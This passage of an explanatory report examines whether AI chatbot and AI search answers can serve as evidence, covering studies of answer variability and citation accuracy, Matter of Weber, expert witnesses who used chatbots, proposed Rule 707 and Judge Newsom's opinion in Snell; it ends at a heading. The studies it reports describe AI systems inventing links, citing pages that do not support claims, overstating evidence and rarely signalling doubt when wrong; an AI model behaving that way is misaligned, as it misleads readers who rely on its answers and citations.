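An even stricter test counts only exact matches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) collected trending Google searches, some of which came up more than once. When a repeated search produced an AI Overview both times, the text was identical in 0.06 percent of cases and the set of links in 0.24 percent. One changed link is enough to rule out a match, and some repeats were on different days, so the news may have changed in between.

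Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, which removes that problem, and included ordinary Google results for comparison. The Jaccard index was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Ordinary results also vary, but they only lead to a page, which the reader can cite. With an AI answer, the text that varies is often what the writer has cited.

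They also repeated the queries while signed in to a Google account. The sources were slightly more consistent than in the signed-out test, and ordinary search was still more consistent than AI Overviews. This partly fills a gap in the study by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, who tested only anonymous requests, but this test used only one person's account and covered only Google.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes a test by Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, a marketing research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which sells AI tracking tools. Hundreds of volunteers, using their own accounts and normal settings, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Google 12 requests for recommendations. ChatGPT and Google each gave the same list of brands less than 1 percent of the time. In a second test, 142 people wrote their own requests for headphone recommendations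 for a travelling relative. Almost no two requests were alike, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55 to 77 percent of the 994 answers.

### Changes over weeks and months

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues make no claims about change over days or weeks, which matters because readers may check a citation years later. Schulte and colleagues asked their questions daily for about six weeks. The sources cited on consecutive days had an average Jaccard index between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the topic, compared with 0.32 to 0.43 for repeats within 24 hours. The comparison is approximate because answers without links are handled differently in the two sets of figures, but waiting a day seems to add little to the existing variation.

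Citations do change more over longer waits. Chen and Koudas followed answers about home internet services for 90 days and counted how often the answers cited each page in each two-week period. They then measured how much of the variation in these counts between pages of the same website carried over from one period to another. For ChatGPT, 40 percent carried over between adjacent periods and 14 percent between periods ten weeks apart. For Perplexity, the figure fell from 22 percent to zero.

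Chatbots' opinions may be more stable over time than the links they cite. Vasilyev (2026, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5. Scores from two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. After 25 days, the difference was 0.46 to 0.62 points for four of the five configurations, less than the usual same-day difference between chatbots from different companies (0.67 to 0.88).

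The exception was Mistral's chatbot, which changed abruptly on 27 September, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of the service. Comments became about three times as long, confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale, and the scores became milder. The user could see only a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one. Vasilyev also found two temporary changes in Claude models. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different cutoff date for its training data and wrote longer comments. On five days, including three of those six, Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral scores, with no visible sign of a change.

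*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found similar jumps. Several Claude and GPT models began answering some election questions differently on 3 September 2024 and kept doing so. These models had no web access, so new web pages can't explain the change, and known model updates didn't clearly explain it either.

The longest comparison covers 13 months. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had language models act as an investor and decide how much money to put into startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Four models were tested in September 2025. A year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth had the same name but showed a different pattern of bias. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about four fifths as much as before.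 Facchini calls an audit result "a dated claim", and the same is true of a quoted AI answer.

### Does evidence have to be repeatable?

Some people argue that an AI answer is not evidence because nobody can reproduce it. A New York court reasoned partly this way in 2024, after Microsoft's Copilot gave it three different figures for the same question.

This excludes too much as a general rule. Two opinion polls taken on the same day rarely give identical percentages, but people still treat polls as evidence. Pollsters ask many people instead of presenting one respondent's view as public opinion, and they publish the wording, dates, sample size and margin of error. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of AI search on Reddit, makes a similar point about AI answers, calling each one "one draw from a distribution".

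A writer can report that distribution. If the same item comes first in 40 of 50 runs, the estimate is 80 percent, with a margin of about 11 points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.11). Someone who repeats the test soon afterwards should get a similar share, even though any single answer may differ. Chen and Koudas found support for this when they counted each page's citations separately for odd and even days. The two counts had a correlation of 0.82, despite the small overlap between individual answers.

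Just as a poll is good evidence of what voters think, 50 runs of the same question are good evidence of what a chatbot tells people. They are much weaker evidence that what it tells them is true. A poll can't establish the height of a mountain, and 50 runs are a worse panel than 50 people because they all come from the same system and can all repeat an error from its training. If 80 percent of runs give the same answer, that doesn't mean the answer has an 80 percent chance of being right.

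Repeating a question can still show that a service is unreliable. When only one answer can be right, a service can't be right more often than it gives its most common answer. If its answers split 55/45, it is right at most 55 percent of the time. But a service that gives the same answer 50 times may still be wrong every time. This reasoning does not come from the tests of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, which left out questions with a single answer and never checked whether the lists were correct.

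The court's worry was reasonable for a figure offered as fact, but even a perfectly repeatable figure would have needed checking. Vasilyev makes the same point about the presidential scores: "Robustness is not correctness." Asking a second chatbot helps only partly, because models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes.

Grossman and colleagues came across a Google AI Overview from December 2025 that listed Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua. The fight was not due to start until later that night, so repeating the search could not have verified the answer. The overview cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained the claim.

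## Do the links in AI answers support what the answers say?

A reader had to open the links in the AI Overview to trace the error about the Jake Paul fight. Researchers have checked many thousands of links in AI answers, and the bad ones fail in four ways.

- The address never existed. When European public broadcasters tested AI assistants in 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave believable links to pages that did not exist, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union.) Some of the links pointed to the broadcasters' own sites, and Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles.
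- The page has gone. In Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 10 percent of the links from OpenAI's deep research tool, which writes long reports from many web pages, did not open. The Internet Archive had old copies of about two thirds of the missing pages.
- The page opens but does not support the claim. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal. The Tagesschau page that Perplexity cited contains no such description.
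- An AI wrote the page. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found AI search engines citing 28 apparently AI-written pages from factually.co, a site that calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that "Accuracy is hard."

An AI-written page may contain the same claim as the answer that links to it. The link then counts as support, although the reader has only reached another AI answer.

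### Two measures of support

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later researchers have built on. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their links. Citation precision is the share of links that support the sentence they are attached to.

Suppose an AI search engine answers a question about a small museum in five sentences, with six links, A to F.

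| Sentence | What the linked pages contain | Fully supported? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1974. | A gives the year. B is about parking. | Yes | A |
| It is free on Sundays and closed on Mondays. | C mentions only the free Sundays, D only the closed Mondays. | Yes | C, D |
| It owns 12,000 objects. | E describes the collection but gives no number. | No | None |
| The building was a fish market until a fire in 1950. | F mentions the fish market but no fire. | No | None |
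| Most visitors are schoolchildren. | There is no link. | No | None |

Links fully support two of the five sentences, so recall is 2/5, or 40 percent. Three of the six links count, so precision is 3/6, or 50 percent. C, D and F each support only part of a sentence. A partial link counts only if the sentence's links together support all of it and no single link does, so C and D count but F does not.

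A service can raise one score without helping the reader. If it dropped E and F, precision would rise to 75 percent (3/4), but the answer would be no better supported. If it attached every page on the web to every sentence, recall would be high and precision close to zero. Neither measure shows whether a sentence is true. For example, the claim that most of the museum's visitors are schoolchildren may well be true, regardless of the scores.

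In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people score the answers of four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, 51.5 percent of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Two of the four services have little in common with what people use now, so these figures are mainly useful as a starting point.

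### Two audits of news answers in 2025

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on a simpler task. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into every tool, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that, when pasted into an ordinary Google search, returned the article in the first three results. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* that the tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

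Perplexity answered 37 percent of its 200 queries incorrectly, and Grok 3 answered 94 percent of its 200 incorrectly. Each query was run only once, so the exact scores would probably change in a repeat. But with this many queries, a gap of 57 points is far too large to be chance. The tools also gave little warning that their answers might be wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

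Across 200 queries, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. Other links went to copies of an article on sites such as Yahoo News. Publishers object to this because they lose credit and visitors, but it matters less to someone checking a claim, since a faithful copy supports the claim as well as the original does.

The 60 percent error rate is for one task, finding the source of a quotation, though people sometimes quote it as the rate for AI search in general. Few people use a chatbot for that task, but it is close to what a citation requires.

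The EBU and the BBC used more ordinary questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 of these to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent, including answers with no sources and answers whose links did not support them.

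Gemini accounts for much of that figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be 18 percent.

The wording of the prompts may also have made Gemini look worse. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, which most people don't do when they ask for news. In 54 percent of its answers, Gemini used phrases like "according to RTVE" without a matching link, and the EBU suggests that the instruction may have caused this. But 42 percent of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page, which is a serious failing however the question is worded.

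Long lists of links could be misleading too. Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT nine links in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. Finland's Yle called such links "ceremonial citations".

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of the AI answers it tested that had a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent. Of these studies, this comes closest to a repeated audit, but the figures combine sourcing with accuracy and other criteria, so they can't show how much the links improved.

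### Invented links and dead links

A link in an AI answer may not open because the AI system invented the address or because the page is no longer online. To distinguish the two, Rao and colleagues tested links from ten AI systems and looked up the broken ones in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They concluded that a page had once existed if the archive had a copy from any date, and otherwise counted the address as invented.

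| System | Did not open | No capture | Had a capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Across the ten systems, 3 to 13 percent of links had no archived copy. Rao and colleagues call this a lower bound on the share of invented links, which seems doubtful because a real page that the archive never copied would also count as invented.

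The Internet Archive checked Pew's addresses and found about ten dead pages without an archived copy for every 16 with one, which gives a rough idea of how many links counted as invented may have been real. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's deep research tool, the 6.6 percent of links that were dead but had an archived copy would imply another 4.1 percent that were real but never archived. That is more than the 3.5 percent counted as invented, so the tool may have invented hardly any. For Gemini's tool, the same calculation explains only about 3 of the 13 percentage points counted as invented. None of GPT-4o's failed links had an archived copy, so invention is the most likely explanation, though the sample had only 387 links.

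Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether links open, and let the models replace the dead ones. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16 percent to 0.6 percent, and the other two models also ended below 1 percent. The program can't check whether a working page supports the claim it is cited for.

References without links have similar problems. For *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (2026), Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues asked three versions of ChatGPT and three of Gemini for papers on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine, on three consecutive days. They checked all 1,947 references against medical and scholarly databases. The two most accurate chatbots, both using web search, were GPT-4.1, which got 51 percent right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 41 percent right.

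Many of the others were real papers with a wrong author or a wrong DOI, the permanent identifier that leads to an article. Sometimes only the last digit of the DOI was wrong, which is enough to open a different paper. Between 0 and 26 percent of references were entirely false, depending on the chatbot and the day. Each topic came from a widely cited guideline paper, yet no chatbot named more than a fifth of those papers on all three days. Companies have since replaced the models tested, and newer ones may well do better.

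### What had improved by 2026

Invented links have become rarer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also put 1,000 of the users' prompts to models released in the first half of 2026. Using Rao's categories, they classed 1 to 2 percent of the links as invented.

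Part of the large contrast with Grok 3's 154 error pages comes from the task. The Tow Center asked for the address of one particular article, whereas in ordinary use the services copied nearly all their links from search results. The comparison with Rao's 3 to 13 percent is fairer, although the questions differed there too.

It is much less clear that support has improved.

| Study | Who judged | What they counted | Supported |
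|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | People | Sentences fully supported by their links | 51.5% |
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | People | Links that support their sentence | 74.5% |
| Onweller and colleagues (2026) | A language model | Pairs of a claim and a link, commercial models | 39–77% |
| Amani and colleagues (2026) | Language models | Claims supported by the link right after them | 30–46% |

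The third row comes from *Cited but Not Verified*, in which Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports. For every commercial model, at least 94 percent of the links opened and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the linked pages supported only 39 percent of the claims made by the weakest of these models, GPT-5 Mini, and 77 percent of those made by the best, Claude Opus 4.5.

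These scores may be somewhat harsh. If several sentences came before a single link, the software treated the link as a citation for all of them. The language model acting as judge also failed any claim it was unsure about.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times two models could use their search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were on topic. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. Another possibility is that a model with more material makes more specific claims, which are harder to support. Whatever the cause, a long list of working links is poor evidence that a report is well supported.

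Amani's low figures are partly due to misplaced or missing links, so they don't show how many claims the services made up. Some of the remaining claims had support from a different link in the same answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent had support only from pages that the service had found but not cited. A reader who opens every link would wrongly conclude that nothing backs those claims. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in anything the service found. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims backed by the nearest link.

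A yes-or-no test of support can also miss exaggeration. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) discusses an AI report that favoured one way of generating images over another and cited a paper on a system called Emu3. In that paper, people preferred Emu3's pictures to those of an older system, SDXL, but a table shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on a different test. The citation supports the report's conclusion if the reader considers only the first result.

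Singha Roy and colleagues took the main conclusions from reports by seven AI systems, collected evidence for and against each one from the cited pages, and had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how much the conclusion overstated that evidence. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence. At least 22 percent of conclusions scored 3 or more for every system on every set of questions. The rate was about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini's deep research tool.

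One cause may be that the systems cite pages they haven't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it linked to, presumably relying on search-result summaries for the rest. Yet Luna was among the systems that exaggerated least, so opening more pages can't fully solve the problem.

### When an AI wrote the cited page

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Pangram classed about 16 percent of those 19,154 pages as likely or highly likely to be AI-written.

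Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8 percent, followed by Gemini (14.7), Perplexity (9.4) and ChatGPT (7.3). The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, which don't seem to be calculated on the same base. ChatGPT's 7.3 percent is a share of all the pages it cited, including those that Pangram never examined. If the researchers could extract text from 73 percent of its pages, as they could overall, its share of the pages Pangram examined would be 10 percent.

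These results depend on the detector's accuracy. It made no mistakes on 200 texts written by people before 2022. On 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news, it missed 31 percent. If it misses as many elsewhere and never flags human writing as AI-written, the true share would be about 23 percent (0.16/0.69). This estimate is rough because nobody confirmed that AI wrote all 105 articles, and news articles may be easier or harder to classify than other pages.

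Pages flagged as AI-written are not necessarily wrong. They include papers in PMC, a US government archive of medical research, and Pangram can't show whether an author used AI to generate a whole paper or only to correct the English. The more practical problem is that readers can't tell whether AI was involved. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 flagged pages and found no disclosure of AI use on any of them.

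AI-written pages can give false confirmation to someone checking a claim. If an AI search engine gives a wrong date and links to an AI-written page with the same wrong date, the reader may take them for independent sources when both repeat one model's mistake. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked at who wrote the pages but not at whether the pages were accurate, so they did not test how often this happens.

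### Is it enough to cite the linked page?

Many of these failures would do less harm if writers used AI answers only to find sources, then opened and cited those sources. In the museum example, the writer could cite pages for the opening year and the opening days, but would find nothing to cite for the other three sentences. A writer who copied the links without opening them would repeat all the errors.

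Few readers may open the links, in which case a citation mostly makes a text look reliable. None of these audits counted how often people open them, and the other evidence is indirect. According to CJR, AI search tools accounted for only a small part of the traffic that news publishers received from other sites in early 2025. Some people do click, since Perplexity sent 146,000 visits to the New York Times that January, but we can't calculate how often without knowing how many answers linked to the newspaper. The Financial Times has reported a drop of 25 to 30 percent in readers arriving from search, which is consistent with people stopping at the AI answer but could have other causes. The BBC also found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, and people with that much trust have little reason to check.

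The objection that few readers click links is weaker for published work than for private chats. A newspaper column may have thousands of readers, and one of them can check a footnote and tell the rest. An answer in a private chat usually has only one reader, so its links go unchecked unless that person opens them.

A more serious limit is that the cited page may not contain the evidence. When Radio France asked Gemini about a gesture by Elon Musk, the answer described it as part of his appeal to white supremacists and conspiracy theorists. It credited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page credits "some media outlets" and refers to a Le Monde article that only subscribers can read. A writer who cited the Wikipedia page instead of Gemini's answer would still not have seen who made the claim or why.

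## An expert witness who relied on Copilot: Matter of Weber

Unlike most readers, opposing lawyers have good reason to check a source, and they can question an expert witness under oath about where a figure came from. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an opinion by Judge Jonathan Schopf of the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, an expert witness had checked figures with Microsoft Copilot but could not explain how.

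### A house on Cat Island

Michael Weber died in 2003, leaving a trust for his son Owen, with his sister Susan as trustee. The trust included a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which Susan sold for $485,000 in January 2022. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money.

His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss. Ranson assumed that a sale in 2004 would have left $250,000 after costs, and calculated what it would have grown to in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, a mutual fund that holds shares and bonds. He used Copilot to cross-check the calculations. When he testified, he could not recall his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it arrived at an answer. Nobody could say whether Copilot had allowed for fund fees or taxes. Ranson insisted that people in his field generally accept such tools for expert reports, but he couldn't name a publication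 to confirm it.

Schopf then tried Copilot himself. On a court computer, he asked what $250,000 invested in the fund from 31 December 2004 through 31 January 2021 would be worth. Copilot gave $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. The same question on two other court computers gave $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf accepted that the differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

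Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court. The reply was that experts should verify them first. He concluded that Copilot's developers recognise the need for human supervision, but a chatbot's description of its own reliability is weak evidence of what its developers think.

### How much the variation matters

The highest and lowest of the three figures are about $2,800 apart, or 0.3 percent. The fund would have had to grow 8.64 to 8.66 percent a year to reach them. Few damages estimates are that precise, and Ranson's had much larger problems. He calculated growth from the end of 2004, but the trust did not own the house until 2008. At a steady 8.65 percent a year, three fewer years of growth would cut the total by about $210,000. He also left out the $485,000 that the house sold for.

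Even if the three totals had matched, they could have been wrong. If Copilot had assumed a return one percentage point too high, each would have been about $130,000 too high.

The missing prompt is more serious because Schopf could not repeat Ranson's question. He had to write his own, and Ranson may have asked about different dates or a different starting sum, so the mismatch between their figures doesn't show that either was wrong. The opinion doesn't give Ranson's total, so readers can't tell how far apart the figures were. Schopf's record is better, since he printed his exact question, but he left out the date, the version of Copilot and the full answers.

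The missing sources matter too, because the calculation needs only the fund's returns, which mutual funds publish. If *r* is the return for a period, written as a decimal, then

value = $250,000 × (1 + *r*₂₀₀₅) × (1 + *r*₂₀₀₆) × … × (1 + *r*₂₀₂₀) × (1 + *r*₍January 2021₎).

For example, if a $250,000 investment gains 5 percent in one year and loses 10 percent in the next, it is worth $250,000 × 1.05 × 0.90 = $236,250. Two people who use the same returns will get the same total unless they treat taxes or reinvested dividends differently, and then they can see where their calculations differ. Nobody can check Copilot's total without the returns, and once the returns are in evidence, the total adds nothing.

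### The ruling

Schopf decided the case on grounds unrelated to Copilot. He found that Susan Weber had not breached her duties and so owed no damages, and he had already rejected Ranson's calculations for other reasons. For instance, Ranson had cited an outdated version of the law on trustees' investments and, because of the cost, had skipped the analysis that he himself called the industry standard.

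Schopf discussed AI separately because he thought the issue might be new to his kind of court. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that it should then face a *Frye* hearing. This hearing, named after a 1923 case, tests whether specialists in the field generally accept the method behind the evidence. Schopf gave the example of *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court allowed evidence from DNA-analysis software after experts had explained its mathematics at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed articles. Nobody had offered Schopf anything similar for Copilot.

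The ruling's scope is unclear. Schopf distinguished material that AI generates from material that people prepare with its help, and he required a hearing only for evidence "generated by" AI. A report whose author did the calculations and then checked them with Copilot sounds more like AI-assisted material, so the rule may not cover the expert's report in Weber.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, objected to any special rule for AI. In his blog post *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, he compared Copilot to a spreadsheet. An expert who calculates returns in Excel probably has to hand over the file so that the other side can test the assumptions, and an expert who asks a chatbot should hand over the queries for the same reason. On this view, reminding experts to "show their work" would have been enough.

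Goldman seems right about Ranson, whose failure was ordinary. A full hearing on the science of language models would also cost too much if the aim is only to check a multiplication. But the comparison with Excel is limited, because a spreadsheet contains its formulas and gives the same total when the other side opens it, while a chatbot may answer the same query differently the next day. An expert who uses a chatbot therefore has to save the answers as well as the questions.

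### Other experts who used chatbots

Using a chatbot to confirm an opinion does not always count against an expert. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) describes a federal case in New York about an axe whose head came off and injured its owner. The owner's expert had proposed a safer design. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Intellectual Property Expert's Opinion as to a Safer Design*, he asked ChatGPT about the best way to attach a hammer head only after finishing his report, and the answer matched his opinion. The judge let him testify. His opinion didn't depend on ChatGPT, so the other side could challenge it without knowing how ChatGPT worked.

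Experts who let a chatbot write their reports are in a weaker position. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes a Utah medical billing case in which the plaintiff's expert had ChatGPT generate his report, did not verify it and did not tell the plaintiff.

In August 2026, a Texas jury found the manufacturer 3M partly responsible for a 2020 factory explosion in Houston that killed three people. The plaintiffs argued that 3M had not properly serviced the factory's gas detectors. 3M had paid an engineer $90,000 for a 30-page report in its defence. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that one of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document, titled "citation overlay", that looked AI-generated. The engineer's deposition stopped for three hours while he collected 350 pages of ChatGPT logs.

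The engineer's prompts were worse for 3M than anything in his report. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that he asked for an "exceptional expert witness report" showing that 3M was "0% at fault", and that he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 percent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. 3M tried to have its own expert disqualified, and the plaintiffs called him to the stand instead.

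The jury found 3M 30 percent responsible. Plagiarism Today reports an award of $61.5 million, while *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* (Casady, 2026) reports $62.3 million. 3M plans to appeal. We can't know how much the logs influenced the jurors, who heard three weeks of testimony and repeatedly told the court that they were deadlocked 9–3.

In this trial, the AI answers were poor evidence about the explosion, but they showed that the expert had asked for the conclusion in advance. Nobody could have learned that from the finished report alone.

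A Connecticut case suggests that experts may not be able to protect themselves by keeping no logs. An environmental group suing over a Shell fuel terminal had hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, whose research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents for her. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), the group told Shell that nobody had stored the experimental prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered the group in May 2026 to disclose the prompts that Oreskes and her team had used, apparently the first federal order of this kind.

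A district judge upheld the order in November. He reasoned that if prompts determine which documents an expert reads, they are part of the basis for her opinions, so federal rules require their disclosure with her report. The group has until 18 December 2026 to comply, although no complete record exists. The loss may matter more here than in *Weber*, because anyone can recalculate an investment return, but readers of the report could not tell whether a filter had missed an important document.

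### Proposed Rule 707

In all these cases, the other side had an expert to question. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been considering what should happen when there is no expert to question.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert testimony only if it would help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule covers experts who use AI. But it does not clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, as Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The party might submit the output directly, or call a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and does not know how it works.

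If Owen Weber had sued in federal court and his lawyer had submitted a printout of Copilot's $949,070.97 figure without calling Ranson, Susan Weber's lawyer would have had nobody to cross-examine. The judge might also have doubted whether Rule 702 applied.

The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which went out for public comment in August 2025. It would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" whenever a party offered it without an expert and it would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. The rule would have covered an estimate of investment losses, but probably not a transcript that a customer submits to show that a company's chatbot promised a refund, because reporting what a chatbot wrote takes no expertise.

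Critics disagreed about whether AI evidence offered without expert testimony is already a problem. In January 2026 testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law and finding no example of anyone offering a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that such evidence is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right if the second group meant facial recognition and similar tools, which are not generative AI.

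Most commenters also objected to the rule's text, saying that "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's goals but feared that it would encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that describes how to get AI output admitted without an expert could make doing so look normal.

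The committee redrafted the rule to meet some of these concerns. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests with a low error rate, only in exceptional circumstances.

A note attached to the draft lists things for judges to consider, including which records a system keeps, what it deletes and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". It also suggests that an opponent might discredit AI output by pointing to earlier inconsistent results, much as Schopf did with his three computers.

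At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the new version for comment because it wanted specialists in AI and law to examine the draft first. The rule cannot go forward until the committee publishes it for comment. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called the delay dramatic and reported that the committee was also studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges.

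The committee scheduled a symposium for its October meeting in Boston to consider whether Rule 707 and a companion draft on deepfakes were necessary. The symposium does not seem to have revived the project. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" it amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

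Without Rule 707, an opponent can still invoke Rule 901, which lets a party authenticate computer output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result". But Rule 901 concerns authenticity, and Furman's committee considers the rule's standard of proof significantly lower than the one for expert testimony.

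## Judges who quote chatbots: Snell, Deleon and Ross

Judge Schopf distrusted Copilot partly because it gave three answers to the same question. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, noticed the same behaviour in other chatbots in 2024 and came to see it as a possible advantage. He wanted to know what ordinary people mean by certain words, not to calculate a sum, and his two opinions on the subject are the best case yet for treating an AI answer as evidence.

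### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024) concerned a contractor, James Snell, who built an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. A child got hurt on it, and Snell's insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. The court ruled for the insurer because Snell had denied doing any work on playground equipment when he applied for the policy, so the ruling did not depend on what "landscaping" meant.

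Before the case took that turn, Newsom spent many hours on the meaning of "landscaping". One dictionary tied the word to plants, which would seem to exclude walkways and accent lights. Another tied it to appearance, which would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. Newsom had once regraded his own yard and considered that landscaping.

One of Newsom's clerks then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The reply described changing the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths and fences as well as plants. This matched Newsom's own sense of the word. ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. Google's Bard answered that it depends on the definition and that "There is no right or wrong answer."

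Newsom wrote that both chatbots' answers indicated that Snell's work "just might be landscaping", which is a generous reading of Bard's answer. Readers can check this because he printed the questions and answers in full. But he left out the date and the version of ChatGPT, and Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini when the opinion came out.

Newsom took the answers seriously mainly because of the text that language models learn from. Courts usually read the words of contracts and statutes in their everyday sense, and the models train on an enormous amount of everyday writing, from novels to comment threads. The models can also use context to tell whether "bat" means the animal or the baseball bat.

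Newsom thought the alternatives to chatbots had weaknesses too. Judges can choose among dictionary definitions and rarely explain their choice. Surveys cost too much for most cases. Corpus linguistics, which looks for patterns in large collections of text, depends on which texts the compilers include. Newsom wanted to use chatbots alongside dictionaries, not instead of them. He advised judges to publish their prompts, try several wordings and several models, and ask what a word means rather than whether it covers the facts of the case.

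### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

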